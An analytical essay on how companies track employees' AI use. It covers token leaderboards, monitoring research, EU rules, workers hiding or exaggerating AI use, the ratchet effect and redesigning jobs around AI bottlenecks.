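Asking workers to show impact with AI is different from asking them to use it often. An engineer can show impact with one well-chosen automation that runs every night without her, but she will score badly on any measure of how often she opens the tool. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Accenture, a consulting firm, was counting how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools and would consider this when deciding on promotions.

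In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard, called Claudeonomics, that ranked colleagues by the tokens they consumed. Il Post's *Nelle aziende di tecnologia si fa a gara a chi usa più* (2026) described people in technology companies showing off high consumption to colleagues and outsiders as a sign of productivity. This became known as "tokenmaxxing", which Mousicos (2026) defines in *What is Tokenmaxxing* as maximising one's use of AI to impress managers and co-workers. The Meta leaderboard shows that usage tracking can start without an order from above, but in a company where reviews mention AI, people had good reason to care about their rank.

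Employers then saw the bills, and by June 2026 Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard and Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping how much AI their staff could use (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). When a company switches from encouraging AI use to limiting it, an employee who topped the ranking in spring could be questioned about her spending in summer for the same behaviour.

Tokens are a poor measure of work because they measure a cost. Suppose two programmers fix the same bug. One tells the AI agent which file to look at, and the agent uses 500,000 tokens. The other gives it a vague instruction, and it reads the whole program several times and uses three million. A ranking by tokens gives the second programmer six times the score for a worse way of getting the same result. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports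 that behavioural psychologists advise personnel departments to decide which outcomes they care about before combining data on employees.

Controlling costs is a sound reason for companies to count tokens. One chief operating officer in Anthropic's study, at a startup built around AI, spends 90% of the operating budget on tokens and 10% on people, according to ifanr. A company has to examine its largest expense, but it can do so by team or by project and look at individuals only where the cost is far above normal.

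Employees mainly fear that the count of their AI use will decide who keeps their job. 何 mentions that former Meta employees accused the company of tracking token use and using AI to assess productivity as a basis for layoffs. The article offers no evidence beyond the accusation. But a company that has told its staff that AI use counts in their reviews will have trouble convincing them that it won't affect layoffs.

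### What monitoring does to performance and stress

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring for decades, and in 2022 two teams pooled the results. Ravid and colleagues combined 94 independent samples, with 23,461 people in total, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, although workers had better attitudes toward it when it was more transparent and less invasive.

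Siegel, König and Lazar drew on 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

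These effects are small. If a company monitored half of its workers, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers were more stressed than the company's typical employee, compared with about 46% of the others. Most of the difference in stress between workers has other causes. But on average, the studies found no gain in performance to offset the added stress.

The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Nearly all of that research predates managers' use of language models. Older systems counted keystrokes and timed calls, and an agent that reads everything an employee writes could have a larger effect.

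An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. Aiello and Kolb (1995), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context*, had people enter data with and without monitoring. Skilled participants entered more when monitored, and less skilled participants entered less. If the same holds for document review, monitoring would speed up people who already finish a file in two minutes and slow down those who need ten.

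In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 American workers a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers argue that people who feel controlled shift responsibility for their behaviour to whoever is controlling them. A single experiment with made-up tasks is weak evidence, but the result fits the small positive correlation that Siegel and colleagues found between monitoring and rule-breaking.

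### Whether it matters that the watcher is an algorithm

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared monitoring by people with monitoring by algorithms. They ran four experiments, with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In the first, people recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. In the next two, they came up with ideas while either a human or a supposed AI monitored and evaluated them. In the last, they imagined working in a call centre.

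People under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy in three of the four experiments. They also performed worse in both experiments that gave them a task. In one of these, more than 30% of participants criticised the surveillance when they believed it was AI, compared with about 7% when they believed it was a person. The experimenters controlled what the "AI" told participants, so they were reacting to the AI label.

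The participants had no job at stake and were watched for minutes rather than months. Real employees might get used to being watched, or might mind it much more when their pay is at stake. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in a working company, where employees telephoned customers about loan repayments. The researchers varied who produced the feedback on the calls and who the employees were told had produced it.

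Feedback from AI raised performance by about 13% compared with feedback from human managers, presumably because the AI could analyse more of each call, and more consistently. Telling employees that the feedback came from AI rather than a person lowered performance by about 5%. The two experiments suggest that people work less well when they think an algorithm is judging them, but that useful feedback can more than make up for it. In Anthropic's study, a two-year-old model scored customer-service transcripts, and managers ignored the scores. That system would lower performance by making employees feel judged by an algorithm, without giving them useful feedback to make up for it.

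An employer can also measure results without watching how people achieve them, and the difference may be important. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a huge mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see every production line. He had curtains put around some lines. The factory still counted the phones each line produced, but managers could no longer watch how the workers made them. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%. Behind the curtains, workers could try small improvements without having to explain why they weren't following the official method.

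The finding supports Heil's guess that people try fewer things when others can see them, although phone assembly is very different from office work with AI, and the curtains gave privacy to groups, not individuals. If Heil is right, a tool that reads employees' conversations with Claude could do more harm than a count of finished files, because employees experiment in those conversations. People learning to use AI will have many failed sessions, and labeling those sessions unproductive would count time spent learning as wasted.

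Studies of whether workers believe they are being monitored come closest to the fear in Anthropic's interviews. In *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024) asked 3,508 Canadian workers whether they thought their employers monitored them. Those who perceived more surveillance were more distressed and less satisfied with their jobs. They also reported more pressure, less autonomy and more privacy violations, and these differences accounted for much of the link.

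Because the survey measured perceptions, it would pick up groundless fears along with accurate ones. It also can't establish which is cause and which is effect, since people who already distrust their employer or dislike their job may be quicker to suspect surveillance. The same problem applies to the executives in Anthropic's study who worried about a panopticon, because workers who expect to lose their jobs may well interpret a harmless dashboard as the first step toward layoffs.

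### Why employers monitor, and when workers accept it

Monitoring is already normal in many countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six of them for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It asked about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, with or without AI. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

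Most of the managers said the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable if a tool got something wrong. A similar share said they couldn't easily follow a tool's reasoning. A manager who can't follow the reasoning can't explain an employee's score to her, which leaves her no way to improve it or argue with it. The survey covered only managers, so it doesn't show how often their staff agreed that the decisions had improved.

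Employers have better reasons to monitor staff than suspicion. Some must keep records by law, as many financial firms must for communications about trades. Others need to catch theft or intrusion. Monitoring can also be fairer than relying on a manager's memory, which tends to favour recent work and people who are visible or likeable. An employee whose boss thinks she is slow may be glad of a record showing that she gets the hardest files.

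*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) found that monitoring benefited both restaurants and their staff at 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect employee theft. Theft fell and sales rose, so waiting staff earned more in tips. The paper concluded that this happened mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour, not because the restaurants replaced them. It probably helped that the software looked for theft, which nobody could defend, and that honest waiters earned more when they served more customers. The document reviewers who faced a doubled quota in Anthropic's study did not share in the gain in this way.

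The purpose an employer gives for monitoring also affects how people react to it. In the call-centre experiment by Schlund and Zitek, people felt less loss of autonomy and less desire to resist when the algorithm was meant to help them develop rather than evaluate them. Wording alone won't preserve this benefit for long, because once a manager brings up a "developmental" score in a discussion about someone's pay, the team will learn that the score is used to evaluate them.

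### What EU law requires

Any company in Anthropic's study that has staff in the European Union faces stricter rules there. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such AI, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so an employer that ignored Anthropic's warning against judging individuals with Smart Reports could take on the obligations of a supplier of high-risk AI. The EU's general data protection law, in force since 2018, already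 requires employers to have a legal ground for monitoring and to inform staff about it, and restricts significant decisions made by software alone. A separate directive covers people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. It requires human oversight of automated monitoring and forbids platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

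## What workers do with AI on their own, and why some hide it

Employees often start using AI before their employers do. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 54% of employees in 17 countries used some form of AI at work in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, but only 34% said their organisation did. In a later survey of the same countries, organisations had caught up, and the figures were 67% for employees and 71% for organisations.

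When workers experiment with AI on their own, the person who knows the job also builds the tool. This avoids the main difficulty of automation led by management, which is getting experts to hand over what they know. The company faces that difficulty again when it wants everyone else to have the tool.

### Software by people who don't program

The quality inspector who wrote Python without knowing the language was one of several amateur programmers in Anthropic's study. Huxiu also describes a former airport operations manager who used AI to build software for tracking vehicles, and Faisal mentions staff in sales, operations and finance who now build tools that once needed a developer.

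Only a fifth of the AI-built programs in the study replaced software, while the rest automated manual work, possibly because ordinary software is cheap. The operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruiting dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the cost. Commercial products cost $30 to $100 a month, while a home-made one would have needed someone to maintain it, which isn't a recruiter's job. If an hour of staff time costs the firm $50, a year's subscription costs as much as 7 to 24 hours of work, and a home-made dashboard could easily need more maintenance than that. Manual work can be far more expensive. The retirement-plan check that an accountant in the study automated used to take up to 80 hours, which would cost $4,000 at the same rate.

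Programs that automate manual work also need maintenance. If the chemical plant installs new sensors that report flow in different units, the inspector's program might keep producing figures that look normal but are wrong. Claude could probably fix the program in minutes, but somebody has to notice the error first. If the inspector has left, a successor may not even know which program the figures come from.

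Some companies in the study have set up shared data warehouses and secure platforms for hosting software, so that sales and operations staff can query business data and build their own tools there. This should at least let the companies see which tools exist and who made them.

A program that works perfectly can also create work that a company has no staff to do. One equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but it dropped the feature because it had no customer service staff for those languages.

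### Claude grenades

Workers' experiments with AI can also burden their colleagues. A "Claude grenade" is a long AI-written text that someone sends to co-workers, who then have to work out what it means. Faisal reports that a keen user at one company in the study sent the IT team "seven-page instructions". Some heavy users had Claude write emails to the whole company, and one exasperated colleague said in a group chat that they wouldn't read them.

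Seven pages is about 3,500 words, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. If five people in IT read all of it, they spend over an hour in total before anybody acts on the instructions. Emails to everyone are worse, because if AI saves the writer 20 minutes but 200 colleagues each spend two extra minutes reading the email, the company loses more than six hours overall. The writer will still correctly believe that AI saved her 20 minutes, so adding up employees' own estimates of time saved would overstate what the company gained.

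If the sender hasn't checked the text, the recipient also has to check it as well as read it. A chief investment officer in the study discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. Someone building the forecast by hand would have had to choose the assumptions, and might have noticed they were outdated.

Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's non-technical employees would spend half their working week reading if they read everything their Claude agents produced. Employees there have started building tools to keep track of what the agents are doing. Someone who receives a seven-page AI-generated document from a colleague is in a worse position, because she didn't write the request that produced it and can't tell which pages matter.

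Some bosses have responded with bans. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts how a chief executive at a tech recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after employees inundated her with them. A ban like this mostly catches people whose use of AI is obvious, while those who edit carefully can keep using it and have another reason not to mention it.

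### What workers hide, and from whom

Huxiu describes a legal assistant, Mark, who thought he was about to lose his job when two equity partners called him in to talk about his use of AI. But the partners had noticed that his AI-drafted letters were better than his colleagues' and wanted to know how he wrote his prompts. Mark refused to tell them, or anyone else, because he regarded the method as his own secret.

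An executive at another company found that employees didn't want to reveal that AI was saving them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

Mark's firm already benefits from his better letters, and hiding his method only stops it from getting the same improvement from everyone else. The dog walkers hid the time they saved, so their employer gets the same work as before and none of the saving. If ten employees each save ten hours a week, that is the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs.

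A private equity manager also suspected that some people at companies he had invested in were basically working half days. His suspicion is weaker evidence than the other two cases, because an investor sees little of the staff's daily work and he may have been guessing.

Surveys suggest that keeping quiet about AI is common. Euronews (2026) reports on a survey by the company Use.AI in which 39% of workers admitted to handing in AI-assisted work without saying so. Some 30% had let others praise them for work that was mostly the AI's, and 19% said AI-assisted work had contributed to a promotion. But most workplaces don't require people to disclose AI use, and workers who don't mention it may think it's no more worth mentioning than a spellchecker.

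Freelancers show the same mixture of motives. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 of the freelancers interviewed (39%) would disclose their AI use only if the client asked. Many felt AI use was so widespread that mentioning it would be unnecessary or awkward. Only three (7%) said they wouldn't disclose it at all.

Whether workers deliberately hide their use of AI depends on the audience. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who hide it from managers but talk about it freely with their peers. Junior doctors, for example, admitted to fellow residents and students things that they kept from the senior doctors supervising them. Consultants hid the time they had saved from clients who paid a fixed price, but showed other consultants how they had saved it. The study borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre, in which people drop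 the performance backstage among fellow performers.

A fixed-price client who learns that a job took two days instead of ten will probably ask for a lower price next time. Another consultant can't claim the savings this way, and may offer a useful trick in return. Mark was more secretive because he saw his colleagues as competitors.

When workers hide their AI use, it is harder for their company to learn from them. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) says an organisation may not be able to tell where it is losing knowledge and productivity, or to reproduce good results that it doesn't know came from AI. It also cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's, so asking employees directly about their own use is not reliable.

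### The 7 percent that went to employees

The dog walkers are also relevant to the study's count of who benefited. In that count, 6% of use cases made work less tedious or otherwise better for employees, and only 1% gave them more rest.

Huxiu's examples of happier employees include product developers who make fewer slides and salespeople who fill in fewer reports about customers. An employee of a building-materials company said a series of small automations had been life-changing. At a food company, staff thanked an executive because they could finally take a holiday without worrying about work.

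It is safer for workers to admit to less tedium than to more rest. If a salesperson tells her manager that she's glad to be rid of the reports, the manager will probably be pleased, but if she says that she now has Friday afternoons free, the manager may give her more work. The 1% figure for rest is therefore likely to be further below the truth than the 6% figure for tedium, although nobody can say by how much.

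Bosses have less to fear than workers from admitting that AI saves them time. In *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, Cawley (December 2026) reported that most ordinary workers didn't agree with their bosses that AI had shortened the day. Some of those workers may have been hiding their spare time, but it seems more likely that most had none, since employees who finish early often get more work, whereas bosses can choose to go home.

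### Looking lazy

People can have good reason to hide AI use even when it saves them no time. The workplace software company Atlassian ran an experiment in which 961 American knowledge workers judged identical pieces of writing. When the company told them that AI had helped, they rated the writer as lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation.

Supervisors may react more strongly. Tangermann describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of earning the supervisor's trust, compared with 24% for those who had. In a real office, the supervisor could also read the report and remember how reliable the employee had been, so the gap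 would probably be smaller.

Workers seem to expect this penalty and will do worse work to avoid it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), participants sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. Some knew that a human resources specialist would see how much they relied on the AI. In the control group, where the specialist couldn't see this, the reliance rate was 30.5%. Making it visible lowered the rate by 14%, to about 26%. In rounds where a participant's own answer differed from the AI's and they had to choose between the two, the rate fell by eight percentage points.

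Accuracy fell by 2.7 points as a result. The specialist could also see their accuracy, so participants were giving up visible performance to look less dependent on AI.

The result should depend on what people think the observer wants. The participants expected an evaluator to hold AI use against them. An engineer whose company ranks staff by AI use has the opposite incentive, so tracking would presumably lead her to use AI more, whether or not it helped.

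### The ratchet effect

The dog walkers kept quiet for a much older reason, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Workers hold back because good results lead to higher targets later.

The sociologist Donald Roy saw this in 1944 and 1945, when he spent 11 months as a drill operator in an American machine shop. He described it in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop paid by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. On jobs with a generous price per piece, Roy's colleagues could have earned well over $1.25 an hour, but they stopped at about that level. They warned him that if he earned more, the time-study man would come and lower the price.

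Stopping made sense because the company could respond to higher output by cutting the rate per piece. For example, at five cents a piece, a worker who makes 25 pieces an hour earns $1.25. If she makes 40, she earns $2.00, until the company notices and cuts the rate to just over three cents. She then has to make 40 pieces to earn the $1.25 she used to get for 25.

On badly paid jobs, where the men had little hope of earning much above the 85-cent minimum, they slowed down and collected the minimum. This was the "goldbricking" in Roy's title. It has a different cause from the ratchet effect, because the men would have worked slowly even if the company had promised never to change a price.

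The economist Martin Weitzman modeled the ratchet mathematically in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). The problem was well known in Soviet-style planned economies, where planners raised a factory's target after a good year. In the model, a worker or a factory receives a bonus *b* for each unit of output above the target. The target then rises by a fraction λ of that excess.

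Suppose the bonus is $10 per unit, λ is one half and the employer sets targets once a year. An employee who produces one extra unit this year gets $10. Next year her target is half a unit higher, which costs her $5 if she goes back to her usual output. Because she misses the higher target, it gradually comes back down, and she loses $2.50 the following year, $1.25 the year after that, and so on. These losses eventually add up to the whole $10, so her only gain is getting the money earlier.

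An extra unit is worth *b·r/(r + λ)* to her, where *r* is her discount rate, which measures how much less she values money a year later. At a discount rate of 5%, her $10 bonus is worth about 91 cents. If she expects to leave soon and so cares less about future targets, her rate might be 25%, and the bonus would be worth $3.33. The model predicts that people who plan to stay will hold back the most, and they are often the people who know the job best.

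Language models make the ratchet effect more important in two ways. An AI tool can double somebody's speed at a task within a week, so a manager can raise the target by much more than if the worker had only improved through ordinary practice. Spare time is also easier to hide than it was in Roy's shop, where the men had to loaf within sight of the foreman. Somebody who works from home can finish a report by three o'clock, walk the dog, and send the report at five.

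Some evidence suggests that targets are rising. CIO Dive reports that in a survey of 2,000 workers by WalkMe, a company whose software helps employees use other software, more than half said that because of AI, their managers or teams now wanted more work from them without giving them more time. The document reviewers in Anthropic's study whose quota doubled are an example. But the ratchet effect also requires workers to expect the higher target and hold back because of it. The survey doesn't show how many do, and the dog walkers are only one case.

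### When hiding pays

An employer who suspects that staff are hiding spare time may be tempted to monitor them more closely. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, illustrates what this could achieve and how it could backfire.

An employee has found a way to save *h* hours a week. She values each hour at *v* dollars and could go on saving them for *T* weeks. If she hides the saving, there is a probability *p* that her employer discovers it. In that case she loses the free time and suffers a penalty *L*, such as a missed bonus. Hiding is then worth, on average:

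(1 − p)·h·v·T − p·L

Suppose a worker saves 10 hours a week for 50 weeks by using AI, her time is worth $30 an hour, and the penalty for being discovered is $5,000. The free time is worth $15,000. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding her AI use is worth $12,000 in expected free time minus $1,000 in expected penalties, or $11,000. At 70%, it is worth $4,500 minus $3,500, or $1,000, and at 75% it is worth nothing.

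So monitoring weakens the motive to hide the saving, but the worker also had to find it first. Suppose building the tool takes 40 hours of her own time, which costs her $1,200, and telling her employer about it would bring her nothing. She will build the tool only if hiding it is worth more than $1,200 to her.

| Chance of discovery | Value of hiding | Value after the cost of building the tool | Hours a year the employer can expect to gain |
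|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $11,000 | $9,800 | 100 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $3,800 | 250 |
| 70% | $1,000 | −$200 | 0, because she never builds it |

The last column assumes that the employer takes over all 500 hours if it finds out. More monitoring helps the employer until the chance of discovery reaches 69%. Beyond that point, the employee stops looking for savings, and the employer is worse off than if it had barely monitored her. In a real company, employees would differ in how much they value free time and how long a tool takes them to build, so experimentation would decline gradually.

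New monitoring can therefore look more successful than it is. It reveals time that employees were already saving before they knew about the monitoring, so the company gains extra hours at first. But it can't detect the tools that employees then decide not to build. An employer could avoid much of this by letting people keep some of the time they save, which would give them a reason to disclose it.

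Fear of dismissal has a similar effect. If the employee believes that discovery would cost her the equivalent of $50,000, hiding her AI use is worth only $2,000 to her at a 20% chance of discovery, and at 25% she expects to lose by hiding it.

### The factory with curtains

People also hide things to work better, but the calculation includes concealment only as a way to avoid work. The best evidence comes from the Chinese phone factory where Bernstein put up curtains.

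Bernstein first placed researchers on the production lines as ordinary workers. The researchers learned that their colleagues knew faster methods than the official procedure but stopped using them whenever a manager came near. The workers used lookouts and codes to warn each other. Looking out for managers and switching methods took effort that could have gone into making phones, so the lines did worse when managers were watching.

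For the curtain experiment, he chose four of 32 lines at random, counting the day and night shifts separately. The other 28 continued as before. The curtained lines produced 10 to 15% more defect-free phones per hour, and the gain lasted for months.

The random choice makes it unlikely that the curtained lines were better to begin with. Four lines is a small number, though, and workers might have tried harder because they had been singled out. That kind of enthusiasm usually fades, but the improvement lasted. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does privacy make us productive?* (2012), says only that privacy may raise performance "under certain conditions".

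One of those conditions was probably that the factory kept counting the phones. The phone workers had been hiding their better methods, so privacy let them use those methods all the time. A curtain around the machines of Roy's colleagues would only have made it easier for them to hide how much they could produce.

Mark is more like the phone workers. His firm would lose nothing it has now if it judged his letters and didn't look at his prompts. The dog walkers are more like Roy's colleagues, and counting their results wouldn't expose them, because they deliver as much as before. To find them, the employer would have to look at how people work, which would also mean watching everyone who is trying out something useful.

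### Pretending to use AI

Some workers exaggerate how much they use AI rather than hiding it. PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports on a survey of 1,000 full-time American employees conducted with the analytics company Visier. In the survey, 48% admitted exaggerating their everyday use of AI or their knowledge of it in front of colleagues or managers. The researchers called this "performative AI".

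The survey also points to a likely reason. Of the respondents, 45% felt pressure to use AI but weren't sure they could use it effectively, and only 28% thought their bosses really understood how to use it at work. A boss who doesn't understand AI has trouble telling whether a worker really uses it, so exaggerating is fairly safe. However, the published percentages don't show whether the people who felt pressure were the ones who exaggerated.

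In November, Hale reported in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026) that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them and felt pressured to use it even when it slowed them down.

Estimates of how many workers lie about AI vary a lot. TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* cites a survey by the recruitment firm Howdy.com in which one in six American workers said they lied about using AI to meet expectations at work. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, August 2026) reported that a WalkMe survey found employees had largely stopped faking expertise in AI. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, didn't see this as progress and suggested that their new confidence was unearned.

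The surveys asked about different things, which could explain much of the disagreement. Visier's figure includes anyone who has ever exaggerated their use or knowledge of AI to colleagues or bosses. "Lying" is a harsher word, and fewer people will apply it to themselves. A worker can also stop faking expertise because she now believes she has it, but still exaggerate when her manager asks how often she uses Claude.

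If a company counts how often an employee uses AI and raises her target when she finishes early, she may well exaggerate how much she uses it and conceal how much time it saves her. *The Fabricated Front* describes a worker in a similar position, who was expected to use AI but also to make sure detection software couldn't spot it in the writing.

Exaggerated claims can raise targets even when AI hasn't improved anything. If an employee claims that AI has cut a four-hour task to two hours, her manager might reasonably give her two such tasks in a morning. If the task still takes four hours, she now has eight hours of work to do in four, and she can't explain why without admitting that she made up the saving. Her colleagues may get the same target, even though they never claimed anything.

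## Moving jobs toward what AI cannot yet do

If AI saves an employee time and her manager responds by doubling her target, she has good reason to hide the next saving. The manager could instead move her to tasks that "AI can't yet accomplish", in the words of Cawley's headline. Faisal says the clearest conclusion of Anthropic's customer study is that the most valuable uses of AI are linked to reorganised jobs.

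### Wider jobs and different jobs

Some companies broadened roles so that one person could own a whole process, as with the job that combined product management, design, development and testing. Huxiu describes a company that did this in sales by merging the work of finding potential customers, selling to large accounts and looking after customers after the sale. One person there now deals with a client from the first contact onward.

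Workers with broader roles spend less time waiting for one another. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, one engineer said that a "couple week process" of building something, scheduling meetings and revising it could become a "couple hour working session" with colleagues in the room. Another engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a program that users never see, surprised the designers by building a complicated user interface with Claude.

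AI can be risky because it helps people most with the tasks they are least able to check. A security engineer in the same study said one of Claude's proposals was "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a very talented junior. Someone without a security background might well have accepted it. According to Huxiu, an executive in the customer study described a mediocre engineer with AI as a public menace.

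Other companies moved people to *bottleneck tasks*, the steps that limit the output of a whole process once the other steps are faster. Faisal's examples are code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. Another example is the construction project managers who stopped compiling daily reports and started talking to clients about larger problems.

The managers were easy to redeploy. Talking with clients was already worthwhile before AI, but the morning phone calls left too little time for it, and the managers' knowledge of the building sites was as useful in the new work as in the old. A document reviewer whose expertise consists of her company's approval rules may have no neglected work to move into, and her knowledge may be of little use elsewhere. Redeployment is therefore hardest to offer to workers like her, who have the best reason to resist automation.

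### Why faster drafting can leave output unchanged

An example with invented numbers shows why companies would want to redesign jobs. Suppose a task takes 6 hours of drafting and 4 hours of judgement, such as deciding what to recommend and checking the result. If AI makes the drafting ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 4.6, so the whole task is only about 2.2 times faster.

| Drafting becomes | Total time | Speed-up of the whole job |
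|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 7 hours | 1.4 |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 hours | 2.2 |
| 100 times faster | 4.06 hours | 2.46 |
| Instant | 4 hours | 2.5 |

No improvement in drafting can lift the speed-up above 2.5, because the 4 hours of judgement remain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

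1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. *Augment Engineering* (2026), which proposes a method for working with several AI tools at once, applies it to human review. Under that method, a person checks the work whenever it passes from one tool to another, and those checks set a minimum time that automation can't reduce. A company could lower that minimum by checking only every tenth handover, at some risk.

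The arithmetic is worse for a team with separate roles. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week, six drafting and four judging. Before AI, the drafters have 240 hours and the judges have 160, which is enough for both groups to handle 40 jobs.

| Arrangement | Jobs finished per week |
|---|---|
| Before AI: six draft, four judge | 40 |
| AI drafts ten times faster, same roles | 40 |
| Four drafters move: two draft, eight judge | 80 |
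| All ten do both | 87 |

Automation alone adds nothing to the team's output, because the four judges can still finish only 40 jobs. The six drafters now have only 24 hours of work a week between them. They can see this for themselves, so they can feel insecure even without a dashboard. Moving four drafters to judgement doubles the output, and broadening everyone's role raises it slightly further, because nobody is idle while someone else is overloaded.

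These gains assume that the drafters can judge work as well as the people who already judge it, and that customers want twice as much. If customers still want only 40 jobs a week, the broadened team needs 184 hours, or fewer than five people. Depending on demand, the same reorganisation can therefore make a company's staff more valuable or make half of them unnecessary.

Judging work can also take longer when AI drafts it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, some engineers spent more time on tasks with Claude's help than without it, partly because they had to understand code they hadn't written. If judging an AI draft took 6 hours instead of 4, the job in the example would take 6.6 hours, and the speed-up would fall from 2.2 times to 1.5 times.

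Software companies know this problem well, because an engineer usually has to review a colleague's code before it goes into the product. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes, but their reviews took 91% longer. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, so AI may not explain all of the difference. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on discussions that include a forum thread where someone asks how others manage the "code review bottleneck" when junior developers submit AI code that they haven't checked.

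Human oversight becomes more of a bottleneck as work gets harder. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that AI brought the biggest productivity gains on complex work, which also needs the most human oversight. Peter McCrory, an economist who co-wrote the customer study, told Axios that Claude can produce an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

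### When one bad step spoils the rest

Under Amdahl's law, we add up the hours that tasks take, but tasks can also affect one another's value. A strong legal argument is worth nothing if the lawyer files it after the deadline. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production by multiplying together the quality of every task. He named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

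Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, a worker divides her time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one, she can spend more time on the others.

Suppose the quality of a task equals the number of hours a worker spends on it. If she spends five hours on each of two tasks, she produces 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine does one of them at a quality of 5, she can spend all ten hours on the other, and output doubles to 5 × 10 = 50. Even if the machine's quality were 3, output would rise to 3 × 10 = 30.

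Her remaining task is now harder to automate. When she did both tasks, a machine needed a quality of just over 2.5 at either one to be worth using, but now it would need a quality above 10 at hers. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, and that forecasts that just add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many people lose their jobs.

This is the best theoretical argument for moving people toward what AI can't do, but the example leaves out her salary. A machine of quality 8 would lower output from 50 to 40, and a company might accept that if it no longer had to pay her.

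### The chart of value and change

The theory predicts that AI is worth more where companies reorganise. Anthropic's chart of AI's value against organisational change seems to confirm this, but the interviewees supplied both ratings, and their enthusiasm for a project could have raised both.

The size of a project could produce the same pattern even if everyone rated honestly. Suppose one employee uses Claude to save five hours a week on a spreadsheet, and nobody else's job changes. Another company introduces an agent that saves 40 people five hours a week each, but has to change several jobs to use it. An interviewee would surely rate 200 hours as more valuable than five. Yet each employee saved the same amount of time, and the reorganisation may have added nothing itself, even if it was necessary for a large project. The sample also left out former customers, so the chart probably omits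 some reorganisations that failed.

Research on older technologies gives the claim some independent support. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used data on American firms, not managers' opinions of single projects, and found that information technology and reorganised work complemented each other. Neither work concerns AI agents, but both make it more likely that the pattern in Anthropic's chart is at least partly real.

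A company with 20 similar branches, for example, could test this by giving all of them the same agent and redesigning jobs in ten of them, chosen at random. It could then compare the two groups on finished work, errors, revenue and how closely watched the staff felt.

### Anthropic as an example

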